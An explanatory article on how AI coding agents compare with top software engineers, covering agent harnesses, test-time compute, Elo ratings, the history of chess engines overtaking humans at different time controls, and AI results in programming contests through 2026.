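# How AI coding systems compare with top professional software engineers

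## Who and what is being compared

AI coding systems use large language models to write software from instructions in ordinary language. In the early 2020s, most of them suggested the next line or function as a programmer typed. The usual form in 2026 is the coding agent, which takes a description of a bug or a wanted feature, reads the project's files, edits them, runs the result and corrects it, often without human intervention. Whether agents have caught up with professional software engineers depends on which engineers they are compared with. A contest finalist, a contractor new to the code and someone who has maintained the same program for ten years are all experts, but one agent might outperform the first two and fall well short of the third.

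### How a coding agent works

An AI coding system is built around a language model, a program that takes in a text (the prompt) and computes a likely continuation. It handles text as tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. Simon Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that a model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the software around it has to send the whole conversation again each time. The context window, a fixed limit on tokens per call, caps how long that conversation can grow. A model on its own only produces text, so it cannot open a file or start a program.

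The harness is the software around the model that gives it the tools, memory and budget it lacks on its own. A tool is a function such as "read this file" or "run this command". *Coding agent fundamentals*, a UT Austin lecture, splits each step into three layers. The model outputs a request, such as to run the project's tests. The harness checks that its rules allow the request and passes it on. The operating system runs the tests. In the lecture's example, two tests fail and fourteen pass, and the harness adds that report to the model's next prompt.

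*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, repeats as it works. Each reply from the model is either a tool request or a final message to the user, which ends the turn. After a tool request, the harness carries it out, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. To fix a program that crashes on an empty search, for example, the agent might search the project for the code that handles queries, read two files, edit one, run the tests, get an error message, edit again and rerun the tests. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each one lengthens the prompt. When the prompt passes a set length, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, a step called compaction, so a job of many hours depends partly on what the shorter version keeps.

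Neither the model nor the harness does anything useful alone, so evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together", as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* puts it. A model's score therefore applies only to the harness and budget used in the test.

### What test-time compute buys

Test-time compute is the computation that a user spends while a model works on a task, after developers have trained and released it. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, distinguish methods that deepen a single line of work, through longer reasoning or repeated revision, from methods that widen the search through many independent attempts. Agents can also work as a team and share what they find.

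If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and five tries, that chance is about 83%. Testers call this figure pass@k, and it overstates how useful the agent is unless someone can identify a correct program among the five. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the final success rate as the probability that the pool contains a correct candidate times the probability of choosing a correct one when it does. Picking at random from the five brings the success rate back to 30%. Extra attempts help when checking is easy and reliable, as it often is in programming, where one can run a program on examples with known answers.

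Revision raises accuracy only when it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Yang and colleagues give the net change as (1 − p)r − pd, where p is now the share of first answers that are right, r is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d is the share of right answers that it spoils. Suppose r is 0.3 and d is 0.05. Revision would then raise an agent's accuracy from 50% to 62.5%, but lower it from 90% to 88.5%. On some tasks, a second attempt can't fix a mistake because the first has already done something irreversible, such as sending a message or deleting a record.

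### What engineers do besides writing code

A comparison of code against code covers only part of an engineer's job. In Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*|

The skill in software engineering lies in deciding what code to write, since a problem can have dozens of possible solutions with different trade-offs. The work includes finding out what the customer wants, which is often not what they first asked for, choosing a design that later changes will not break, and keeping the program running for years as the systems around it change.

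Most shared software also has a review process for changes. The code is kept in a repository, which records every change, and contributors submit proposed changes to it. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, reads each proposal, may ask for corrections, and then either merges it (accepts it into the main code) or rejects it. Maintainers have to look after the changes they merge, so they have reason to care whether the code is clear and fits the project, as well as whether it runs.

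### Four choices behind every comparison

A human baseline is the measured result of people who attempted the same task as the AI under stated conditions. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average. The contractors generally get the same instructions as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers because they start each task with little background. Someone who maintains the code would often make the same repair faster because they already know where the fault is likely to be. Programming contest finalists are a more selective group. They are exceptionally quick at hard, precisely stated problems, but their results don't show how well they would maintain a payroll system.

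Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, testers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how long they had, and where their test differed from the AI's. These details also matter when comparing AI coding systems with software engineers.

Some programming tasks have an exact answer, so a program is correct only if it produces the right output for every input. Others, such as making a calculation run faster, have a score to maximise and no known best solution. Others involve changing existing software, where most of the difficulty may be in understanding the existing code. In an open project, even the goal is partly undecided. Tests tend to use the more clearly defined tasks because they are easier to grade. METR (2026) notes that all the tasks in one of its suites are self-contained, whereas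 most human work that lasts months requires collaboration.

**How the work is judged.** Hidden tests are automatic checks, unseen by the agent, that decide whether its code counts as correct. For a bug fix, they usually include tests that failed before and must now pass, and tests that passed before and must still pass. Hidden tests are fast and repeatable, but they cover only what the test writer thought of, and they can reject good work. In an example from Anthropic, the agent is told to write a script but not where to save it, and the tests look in one particular place. On tasks with a score, a program calculates the score, which can be used to rank two working solutions. A human reviewer can weigh design and readability but costs much more, and two reviewers may disagree. Some testers use a second language model as the reviewer, which costs less but needs to be calibrated against human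 judgement.

**The time budget.** "The same amount of time" has at least four meanings:

| Rule | What each side gets |
|---|---|
| Equal clock time | The same interval from start to finish, nights and meetings included |
| Equal working time | The same number of hours of actual work, whenever they fall |
| Equal cost | The same sum of money, for wages or for computation |
| Unlimited time | As long as either side still makes progress |

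Ten copies of an agent running in parallel for an hour use one hour of clock time and ten hours of working time. An engineer may take two days to complete eight hours of work.

A comparison at equal cost has to include more than the model provider's charges. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* reports only those charges per task, which leaves out infrastructure, engineering and supervision. If an engineer spends an hour checking the agent's work, that hour should count toward the agent's cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposes dividing the price of an agent's work on a task by the hours a person would need for it, which gives an "hourly" cost that can be compared with a wage. He points out that METR's headline figures are meant to show the best performance a model can reach regardless of cost. That is a reasonable thing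 to measure, but an employer with a budget needs to know how well a model performs at a given cost.

Whether the engineer or the agent ranks higher can depend on whether they are compared at equal time or equal cost. In an invented example, each writes a program that plans routes for delivery vans, and a scoring program marks the plans out of 100. The engineer costs $100 an hour and reaches 85 after eight hours. One run of the agent costs $10 an hour and reaches 80 in the same time, so the engineer wins at equal time. But the engineer's day costs $800, which would pay for ten eight-hour runs of the agent. Run at the same time, the best of the ten scores 88, so the agent wins at equal cost, though neither side's skill has changed. The second result also depends on having the scoring program. If only an experienced dispatcher could tell a good plan from a bad one, the $800 would have to cover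 the dispatcher's time too.

### Elo ratings

Where results take the form of one competitor beating another, testers often turn them into Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess. A rating is a number for playing strength, and only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

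A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. When two players have equal ratings, d is 0 and the expected score is 0.5. For a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 76%. The international chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2023) gives the same figure. A 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one, or an expected score of about 91%.

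FIDE changes a player's rating by the difference between their actual and expected scores, multiplied by 20 for most established players rated below 2400. A player rated 200 points above their opponent therefore gains about 5 points for a win and drops about 15 for a loss.

The programming contest site Codeforces uses a formula close to Elo's to calculate the probability that one contestant finishes above another, as its founder Mike Mirzayanov explains. Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to agents on tasks with a score, treating an agent at each budget as a separate player. They prove that the best of n independent attempts rates 400 × log₁₀(n/m) points above the best of m. Each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to score highest, so the top one is in the group of n with probability n/(n + m), which makes the odds n to m. An agent given ten attempts therefore rates 400 points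 above the same agent given one, even though its skill on each attempt is the same.

A rating is meaningful only within the pool of competitors that produced it, so a programming contest rating of 3000 can't be compared with a chess rating of 3000. A rating also applies only to a particular time control, the limit on how long each player may think. In its online arena, FIDE gives the same person separate ratings for rapid, blitz and bullet chess.

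## How chess engines overtook people at fast play first

Chess has the longest record of people and machines doing the same task under several time limits. Each player has about five minutes for the whole game in blitz, roughly 15 to 30 minutes in rapid, and two hours or more at tournament pace (also called classical). In correspondence chess, a player may take days over one move. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, caught up with the best human players first at blitz and rapid, roughly ten years later at tournament pace, and last in correspondence play. If coding agents follow the same course, they will outdo engineers given an hour for a job well before they outdo those given a month.

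### Blitz and rapid

In 1992 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about 35 informal blitz games in Cologne against a test version of Fritz, a program for ordinary PCs, and lost four. According to ChessBase (2021), the company behind Fritz, he had never lost to a computer before. *Somr results of computers before 1998* (Young, 2004), a forum list of early results, includes only 11 games but has the same four losses.

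Fritz then played in a one-day tournament of five-minute games in Munich on 20 May 1994. Hartston (1994), in *Chess*, reported that it beat Kasparov, Short, Anand, Kramnik and Gelfand and tied with Kasparov for first place. ChessBase puts its performance rating (the rating that would predict the score it made) above 2800, in a field of 17 grandmasters whose ratings averaged 2625. Kasparov spent the half-hour before the playoff working out how to play against a machine, and won 4–1. So Fritz could win single games against anyone at this speed, but it probably wasn't yet the champion's equal over a longer match.

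At the end of August 1994, Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of the Intel Grand Prix, a rapid chess tournament in London, by winning their first game and drawing the second (The Independent, *Summary*). Genius, his first opponent, was running on a new Pentium processor that made it ten times faster (Hartston, 1994, *Not you again! I'd sooner play chess against a computer*). Each side had 25 minutes for all its moves (The Independent, *Etcetera / Chess*). Genius then beat the grandmaster Predrag Nikolić but lost to Anand in the semi-final, where it moved a pawn two squares when moving it one would have drawn easily (The Spectator, 1994). Kasparov won a rematch in Cologne by 1½–½ against a faster version, though The Independent called it "a close shave".

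These programs were much less impressive at slower speeds. Fritz, also on a Pentium, scored 5½ out of 11 at a grandmaster open in Bad Godesberg, where players had two hours for forty moves. ChessBase gives its performance rating there as 2452, about 350 points below its performance in Munich. The comparison is imperfect because some of the lower-ranked masters had prepared with their own copies of the program, and Fritz performed at about 2650 against the four grandmasters it met.

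A match in 1998 gives a better comparison because the same player faced the same program at three speeds. Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, played eight games against an engine called Rebel 10. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two 15-minute games 1½–½, but Anand won the two slower games, played at tournament pace, 1½–½. Eight games are too few to prove much.

### Tournament pace

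Results depended on the strength of the human player as much as on the time control. Deep Thought, a research machine, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament in 1988, but Kasparov won both his games against it the following year. Its successor, IBM's Deep Blue, played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and won the opening game, the first that a reigning world champion had lost to a computer at tournament pace. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. An upgraded Deep Blue won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½.

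Engines probably overtook people some time after that rematch, though popular accounts tend to date the overtaking to the match itself. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that the win doesn't imply Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. Deep Blue won by one point over six games. IBM's team could study hundreds of Kasparov's games while he had no access to the machine's recent ones, and he blundered early in the deciding game.

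Deep Blue also had far more computation than an ordinary engine. It examined 200 million positions a second. Coding Horror's *Chess*, written by the programmer Jeff Atwood about a decade later, reports 4.45 million a second on a new home PC. That PC would have needed more than two hours to examine as many positions as Deep Blue did in three minutes, so equal time limits can allow very different amounts of computation.

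Engines on more ordinary hardware reached the champions' level at tournament pace in the early 2000s. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, drew 4–4 with Deep Fritz in Bahrain in October 2002. The conditions favoured him because he had practised for months against a copy of the program and could adjourn a long game overnight and analyse it with Fritz's help. Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior in early 2003 and drew another match against a computer that November. When the November match began, the annotators Mueller and Mig (2003), in *Kasparov,G*, still considered it an open question whether humans or computers were stronger.

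The contest between engines and top grandmasters didn't stay open long. Teams of engines beat teams of leading grandmasters 8½–3½ in 2004 and 8–4 in 2005, and the machine Hydra beat Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world, 5½–½. Ruslan Ponomariov's win over Fritz on 21 November 2005 is the last known human victory over a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. In late 2006 Kramnik lost to Deep Fritz 4–2. He drew four games and lost two, one of them by overlooking a checkmate in one move.

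Years of drawn matches misled some careful observers about how soon engines would pull ahead. Jeff Atwood's blog Coding Horror quotes the statistician Jeff Sonas, who found that the top 20 players were drawing their matches with engines and the rest of the top 200 were still scoring 35% to 40%, as they had a few years before. Sonas saw no sign that engines were about to pull away, and Atwood agreed, expecting little more from faster hardware and better algorithms. Both were proved wrong within a few years. In 2009 an engine on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, one ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate, so most of the gain had to come from better software.

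Ratings give a similar date for the overtaking. AI Impacts puts it in 2006, when the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish computer chess list, against a human record of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts it in 2005, using a different engine from the same list. Both dates are approximate, because engines by then were rated on games against each other, so their ratings aren't directly comparable with human ones. The gap is now too large for that to matter much. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) lists the engine Stockfish 16 at 3544 and puts world championship strength at about 2800. Taken at face value, those ratings give the engine an expected score of about 99% against a player of that strength.

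### Correspondence chess

People held out longest against engines in correspondence chess. Around the time Hydra beat Adams decisively, it lost correspondence games to Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who was free to consult other engines. Most high-level correspondence wins since then have also gone to people working with engines. Few strong players have taken on engines at this pace without help, so any date for when engines alone became better than people alone is a guess.

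The engines may also have been weaker at correspondence chess than they needed to be, because their developers tuned them using fast games. Developers test each change to an engine over thousands of games, so each game has to be short, often less than a minute. In correspondence chess, an engine may run for days on one position. An engine built for correspondence play might have ended the human lead sooner.

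### Why extra time helped people more

Both people and engines play better with more time, but in the 1990s people seem to have gained more from it. Hartston's Munich report partly explains why. A strong player who sees a hole in a pawn structure can judge from experience whether it will become a weakness, without calculating the 10 or 20 moves until an enemy piece lands there. Engines of that period were much worse at this and relied on search.

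A typical chess position has around 35 legal moves, and even an engine that discards most lines early has to do several times as much work to look one move further ahead. If the factor is six, doubling the thinking time extends the search by about 0.4 of a move. A person looks at a handful of lines and can use an extra hour to study the ones that matter and to catch oversights, which decide many blitz games. Engines rarely make such short-range mistakes, so they gain less from having time to fix them.

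Programmers worked to make the search more selective. ChessBase quotes Frans Morsch, Fritz's programmer, on one method, null-move search, in which the program tests what happens if one side moves twice in a row. If the two moves achieve nothing, the first contained no threat, and the program doesn't need to search it in depth. Morsch said this made Fritz ten times faster but caused a few oversights.

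Making an engine ten times faster, through software or a new chip, helps it as much as giving it ten times the thinking time, without helping its opponent. In later tests, engines gained very roughly 70 rating points for each doubling, and less as the search got deeper. Ten times the speed is about 3.3 doublings, so at that rate it would add about 230 points at every time control.

### Deriving the crossover time

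A simple model lets playing strength rise by a fixed number of points each time the thinking time t doubles:

strength = a + b·log₂(t)

Here a is the strength at one minute and b is the gain per doubling. Write a_h and b_h for the person, and a_m and b_m for the machine. Subtracting one strength from the other gives the machine's lead:

lead = (a_m − a_h) − (b_h − b_m)·log₂(t)

If people gain more per doubling, b_h is larger than b_m and the lead shrinks as the game slows down. The crossover time T is the time limit at which the lead reaches zero, so log₂(T) = (a_m − a_h)/(b_h − b_m). In practice it is easier to start from a lead that someone has measured. Suppose the machine leads by L points at time t₀ and loses s points per doubling, where s = b_h − b_m. The lead lasts for L/s doublings, and therefore

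T = t₀ · 2^(L/s)

Suppose a machine leads by 100 points at 5 minutes and loses 20 points of that lead each time the time limit doubles. Its lead is gone after five doublings, so the crossover is at 5 × 32 = 160 minutes. If its developers then improve it by 60 points at every time limit, its lead at 5 minutes becomes 160 points. That lead lasts for eight doublings, which moves the crossover to 5 × 256 = 1,280 minutes, or more than 21 hours.

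| Minutes per side | Lead before | Expected score before | Lead after | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +100 | 64% | +160 | 72% |
| 20 | +60 | 59% | +120 | 67% |
| 160 | 0 | 50% | +60 | 59% |
| 1,280 | −60 | 41% | 0 | 50% |

The machine's score in five-minute games has risen only modestly, from 64% to 72%, but the range of time limits at which it leads has grown eightfold. Each gain of s points doubles the crossover time, so if a machine gains the same number of points every year, its crossover time grows exponentially. At 60 points a year, with s fixed at 20, the crossover time would rise from under three hours to about a week in two years.

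To someone who always plays at the same pace, chess engines can seem to overtake people abruptly. Jones's *Horses* describes the same pattern in transport. Steam engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and for the first 120 years this made no difference to horses. Then, between 1930 and 1950, 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared.

The forecast is very sensitive to s. A 60-point improvement multiplies the crossover time by 64 if s is 10, but by only 2.8 if s is 40. If the machine learns to use long periods as well as people do, s falls to zero and there is no crossover, so whoever leads at five minutes leads at every pace. Improving how well a machine uses long periods can therefore matter more than an equal improvement in its first answer.

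The value of s in 1990s chess was probably well above 20. Fritz's drop of 350 points from Munich to Bad Godesberg, over at least 4.6 doublings, suggests about 75 points per doubling. Six games from Anand's match with Rebel suggest about 90. Rebel scored 75% at blitz, which corresponds to a lead of about 190 points, and 25% at the slow pace, which corresponds to a deficit of the same size. The difference is 380 points over about four doublings. If Anand had only drawn the slow games, the estimate would be half as large. These estimates are too rough to show much more than the direction of the slope.

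They do allow a rough test of the model. The top rating on the Swedish list rose from 1631 in 1984 to 2902 in 2006, or about 58 points a year. With s at 75, the crossover time should have doubled about every 16 months. In fact, engines were roughly competitive with the champion at 5 to 25 minutes in 1994 and at about three hours in 2002 and 2003, so the crossover time doubled every one and a half to three years. The model gets the general pattern right but predicts somewhat faster doubling than occurred, perhaps because points won against other engines are worth less against people.

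### The exception in Go

The chess pattern may not hold in other games, such as Go. In October 2015 Fan Hui, the European champion, played ten games against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo won all five formal games, in which each player had an hour plus some extra time. In the five informal games, the players had only about 30 seconds a move, and Fan Hui reportedly won two. AlphaGo did better at the slower pace, the opposite of what happened in chess.

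The result could easily be chance. If pace made no difference and Fan Hui won two of the ten games, there is a 22% chance (10/45) that both wins would be among the five fast games. But there is also a plausible mechanism. AlphaGo used neural networks to pick out the few moves worth examining and to judge the resulting positions. Strong human players use their time in much the same way, so there was less reason to expect them to gain more than AlphaGo from each doubling of thinking time.

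In Go, people had no lasting advantage at slow play either. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, with two hours per player. A later version won 60 fast online games in a row around the start of 2017, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 with three hours per player. The whole transition took less than two years in Go, whereas chess engines took more than ten years to go from beating top players at blitz to beating them at tournament pace.

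In the model, this would mean that s was close to zero or even negative. When s is negative, the person leads below the crossover time and the machine leads above it. Researchers have to measure each kind of task and each generation of machine to find out whether people gain more than machines from extra time.

### From chess to programming

Writers who use chess to think about AI have drawn various lessons from it, most of them unrelated to time limits. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* applies the chess timeline to general reasoning and proposes that AI is now at "a 1989 moment". By 1989, engines had beaten several grandmasters. Deep Blue's win came eight years later, and complete dominance took about another ten. But engines overtook people at different times depending on the pace of play and the level of the opponent, so a forecast of this kind needs to specify a time limit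 as well as a date.

*Deep Blue*, an essay about programming, discusses what happened to the chess players. People still play chess against each other, and become famous for it, because it is a sport. Programmers can't count on the same protection, because most people don't care who wrote a prototype as long as it works. The crossover also matters differently in programming, because an employer with a two-day deadline can use whatever does best in two days, while a chess federation can keep machines out of its tournaments at every pace.

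Some programmers say that a programming contest differs from ordinary software work as speed chess differs from slower chess, in that it is the same game with less time and fewer awkward cases to handle. Others reply that the difference is more like the one between speed chess and war, so skill at contests tells you little about skill at the job. If the first group is right, agents should win at short time limits and then at longer and longer ones. The AtCoder finals are evidence about short time limits. A person narrowly won the open-ended division in 2025, and an OpenAI model easily beat the top programmers in 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compares people and agents at several time limits.

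The second group has a point about the task, though. A chess player with more time faces the same board and rules, while an engineer with more time usually has a bigger job. Part of a month's work goes into finding out what the customer wants or waiting for a reply. An agent might keep its lead for 30 hours on a fixed, well-specified problem and still be unable to do a 30-hour job in which the requirements change halfway through. The crossover time describes performance on the fixed problem, not the length of job an agent can handle.

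Chess also has one clock and one player on each side, whereas a company can run many copies of an agent at once. The best of two independent attempts rates about 120 points above a single attempt. In the worked example above, 120 extra points would multiply the crossover time by 64, even though neither the agent nor the engineer had improved. The gain against a person might be smaller, but the tester still has to fix the number of copies or the budget to define a crossover time for software. A company can also add engineers, but they have to divide the work and keep each other informed.

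Software is also harder to grade than a chess game, because a person often has to judge its quality. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggests that AI systems may do better on work that a program can score, partly because developers now train them on such work, and that tests of this kind might therefore overstate how useful the systems are in practice. If so, the same agent on the same job would have a shorter crossover time when a maintainer judges the result than when hidden tests do.

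## Programming contests

Programming contests are more like a chess tournament than any other test of programmers is, because every entrant gets the same problem and time limit, and a program grades the solutions. In 2022 the best AI system finished around the middle of the field in simulated contests on Codeforces. By the end of 2026, AI systems had outscored every human entrant in contests lasting from four hours to two days.

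### Exact answers and open-ended scores

In an algorithm contest, each problem has an exact answer. A contestant submits a program, and the organisers run it on hidden tests, usually with a limit of a few seconds per test. Trying every possibility would give the right answer but take far too long, so the difficulty is finding a faster method. For example, a simple problem might be to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of a million numbers, some of them negative. There are about 500 billion stretches to check, but a program that keeps a running total, and restarts it whenever it falls below zero, has to read the list only once. Contest problems require similar ideas that are much harder to spot.

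The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, sets six such problems over two days, three in each five-hour session. According to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), each problem carries 100 points, divided among subtasks with easier and harder inputs, so a correct but slow program earns some of the points. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs per problem. The World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university students, are stricter. Teams of three share one computer for five hours, and a program that fails a single test earns nothing.

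Heuristic contests set optimisation problems, where any valid answer gets a score and nobody knows the best possible one. The Japanese site AtCoder runs one of the largest series. In one past task, contestants had to write a program that picks 50 of 1,000 delivery orders and plans a short route through their pickup and drop-off points. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* (2025) puts the number of combinations at roughly 10^200. Contestants write a program that finds a decent route in two seconds, then spend the rest of the contest making it find shorter ones. According to *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025), some contests in the series last about four hours and others one to two weeks, and a typical one draws around 1,000 people, including professionals who do this work for industry.

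Some researchers expected AI to reach the top of heuristic contests first. In *Amplifying human performance in combinatorial competitive programming*, Veličković, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a mediocre program still earns points in these contests, that contestants can often see the test inputs, and that even the best contestants don't know the best possible score. In an algorithm contest, a program that misses one special case can score nothing. The researchers wrote the framework of a solution for each of eight past qualifying rounds of Hash Code, a team contest that Google used to run, and had a language model improve the part that decides which step to take next. The results would have beaten the top human team in five of the eight rounds. But the model relied on frameworks written by people, and it may have seen solutions to these old problems in training.

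### The record in algorithm contests

DeepMind's AlphaCode, which ranked near the middle of the field in 2022, generated huge numbers of candidate programs and filtered them. Its successors passed the 85th percentile on Codeforces. In November 2024, according to Veličković and colleagues, the highest reported Codeforces rating for an AI system was still below 1900, while the strongest human contestant, Gennady Korotkevich, had passed 4000. Under the Elo formula, someone rated 2,100 points below an opponent has an expected score of about one in 180,000. Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025) reported that by July 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson was placing models like the company's o3 among the top 100 in coding and maths contests.

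OpenAI's results at the IOI improved just as fast. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) puts the company's 2024 system, which was built specially for the contest, at the 49th percentile. The IOI gives medals to about half its contestants, so this was just short of a bronze. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025) reports that in 2025 OpenAI used a group of general-purpose models and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, with the same five-hour sessions and 50-submission limit.

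At the ICPC finals later in 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, which would have put them first. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model needed nine submissions to solve the last, which no human team solved. The lowest-ranked team to win a gold medal solved nine problems. An OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025) that the models could compile and run their programs but had no internet access.

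The contestants at the IOI and ICPC are students. AtCoder invites only the twelve people with the best results over the previous year in each division to its World Tour Finals in Tokyo, whether or not they are students. In 2025 OpenAI's models weren't yet strong enough to enter the algorithm division. In July 2026 an OpenAI system entered and solved all five problems within the seven-hour limit, scoring 8,300 points. The best human finalist scored 4,300, which must have come from problems A, B and D, given the point values in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) and the fact that only the OpenAI system solved C or E.

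The system and the finalists found different problems hard. The system solved A, B and C within about an hour, though none of the twelve finalists solved C. It took about three hours and several failed attempts to solve D, which at least one finalist also solved. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. In tests on earlier contests, the system had typically finished all the problems in under an hour. The Decoder also quotes Przemysław Dębiak, the Polish contestant known as Psyho, as saying that AI used to either find a solution quickly or be helpless. The system's success on D after hours of work shows that it has started to benefit from working for long periods, which is where people used to have the advantage.

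The IOI followed in August, in Tashkent. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reported that Xu Qiwen of China came first among nearly 400 contestants, with 498.27 points out of 600. During the same sessions, Ficek and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA ran their own system on the problems and scored 535.4. They believe it was the first AI system to outscore the top human on any IOI problem set. Five later runs of a simpler version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so at least one was slightly below Xu's score.

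By October the margin was much larger. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that tests models, lists Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 100% on three years of IOI problems, including the 2026 set, which came out after the models were trained. A perfect score on that set is 600 points, about 100 more than Xu's. Gemini averaged 24 minutes per problem and GPT-6 Astra about 32, while the contest allows 100. The IOI is no longer useful for comparing the best models or measuring how far ahead of people they are.

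### The record in heuristic contests

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, built ALE-Agent, a coding agent for optimisation problems, and entered it in live AtCoder contests in 2025. It came 154th in one contest and then, on 18 May, 21st among more than 1,000 people in a four-hour contest.

OpenAI entered a model in the heuristic division of the World Tour Finals two months later. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes it as a specially adapted model comparable to o3. The finalists had ten hours to work on one problem, AtCoder's *Group Commands and Wall Planning*. A program had to bring a number of robots to their destinations on a grid. Before the robots moved, it could add walls and sort the robots into groups that could each be moved with a single command. A wall could stop one robot while the rest of its group moved on, so a good set of walls depended on the grouping, and both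 depended on the routes. The model led for most of the day but finished second to Dębiak, who won by 9.5%, with about 1.81 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion.

ALE-Agent won a contest for the first time on 14 December 2025, when it beat 804 human entrants in the four-hour AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. According to Sakana AI, the agent submitted nothing for the first two hours, took first place with its first program, briefly traded the lead with a contestant called yosupo, and stayed ahead from about two and a half hours on. However, its results over all its contests gave it a rating of 2592, which would put it 66th among active AtCoder users.

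The World Tour Finals of July 2026 gave contestants two days for a heuristic problem that the organisers thought would suit people. OpenAI's system won easily. Dębiak told Understanding AI that he guessed people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but he stressed that this was hard to predict.

### How people and ALE-Agent approached the same task

In Contest 058, a program had to plan production by deciding what to upgrade at each of 500 steps. Some machines made apples, others made those machines, and so on up several levels. Upgrades at higher levels take longer to increase apple output, but their effects compound. In a simplified version, an apple machine makes one apple per step, and a machine-builder makes one apple machine per step. With 500 steps left, the apple machine will yield 500 apples and the machine-builder 124,750. With two steps left, the apple machine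 will yield two and the machine-builder one. A good plan therefore starts at the higher levels and moves down at the right moment. It also chooses early which of several product lines to build up.

Hiroomi Nochide, the professional optimiser who wrote the problem, expected contestants' programs to work in two stages. They would first draft many overall plans, using a greedy method (one that takes whatever step looks best at the time) or something similar, and then improve the promising ones by simulated annealing. This technique makes random small changes to a plan and keeps the ones that help. Early on, it also keeps some that make the plan worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck at the first plan that no small change can improve. On this problem, small changes can rarely switch a plan from one product line to another, which is why the first stage seemed so important.

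ALE-Agent's program also began with a greedy plan and improved it by annealing. But its annealing made much larger changes too, removing a big part of the plan and rebuilding it greedily. It also gave machines some value before they started running, so the greedy method would invest in them early enough. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees these contests at AtCoder, said the solution went beyond what the author had expected. He also noted that yosupo, who came second, had used large changes, so a person found the same central idea within the same four hours.

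ALE-Agent could try many more things than a human contestant could. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises their program at most a dozen times in four hours. During the contest, ALE-Agent made 4,773 calls to two commercial models, about 20 a minute. Nochide had expected the problem to be hard for AI because a greedy method for it seemed to require insight from experiments. After reading the agent's logs, he thought people were still better at that part, but that the agent had made up for it by trying more things.

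### Whether machines won the short contests first

In chess, engines won at short time limits first. The live contest results fit that pattern only loosely.

| Contest | Time limit | Human side | AI system's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic Contest 047, May 2025 | 4 hours | Over 1,000 entrants | 21st |
| World Tour Finals, July 2025 | 10 hours | Invited finalists | 2nd |
| Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 4 hours | 804 entrants | 1st |
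| World Tour Finals, July 2026 | 2 days | 12 invited finalists | 1st |

The first win came in a short contest, but different companies built the systems, the finals had a much stronger field, and the models improved a great deal between events. OpenAI's 2025 model might have won an ordinary four-hour contest that summer if it had entered one.

Imajuku and colleagues tested models on 40 past AtCoder problems and found that most did better on those from short contests. They used AtCoder's performance scale, an Elo-like number on which the average entrant scores about 1,250. On a ten-problem subset, the best version of ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on problems from short contests and 1,474 on problems from long ones, still above the average entrant. The agent had only four hours on every problem, while people in the long contests had had 200 hours or more. So although the gap looks like the chess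 pattern, the test is weak evidence of what the agent could have done with two weeks. Sakana AI did report other trouble on the long problems, which more often need an algorithm designed from experiments. In its account of the December win, it still listed tasks of several days or more as something to work towards.

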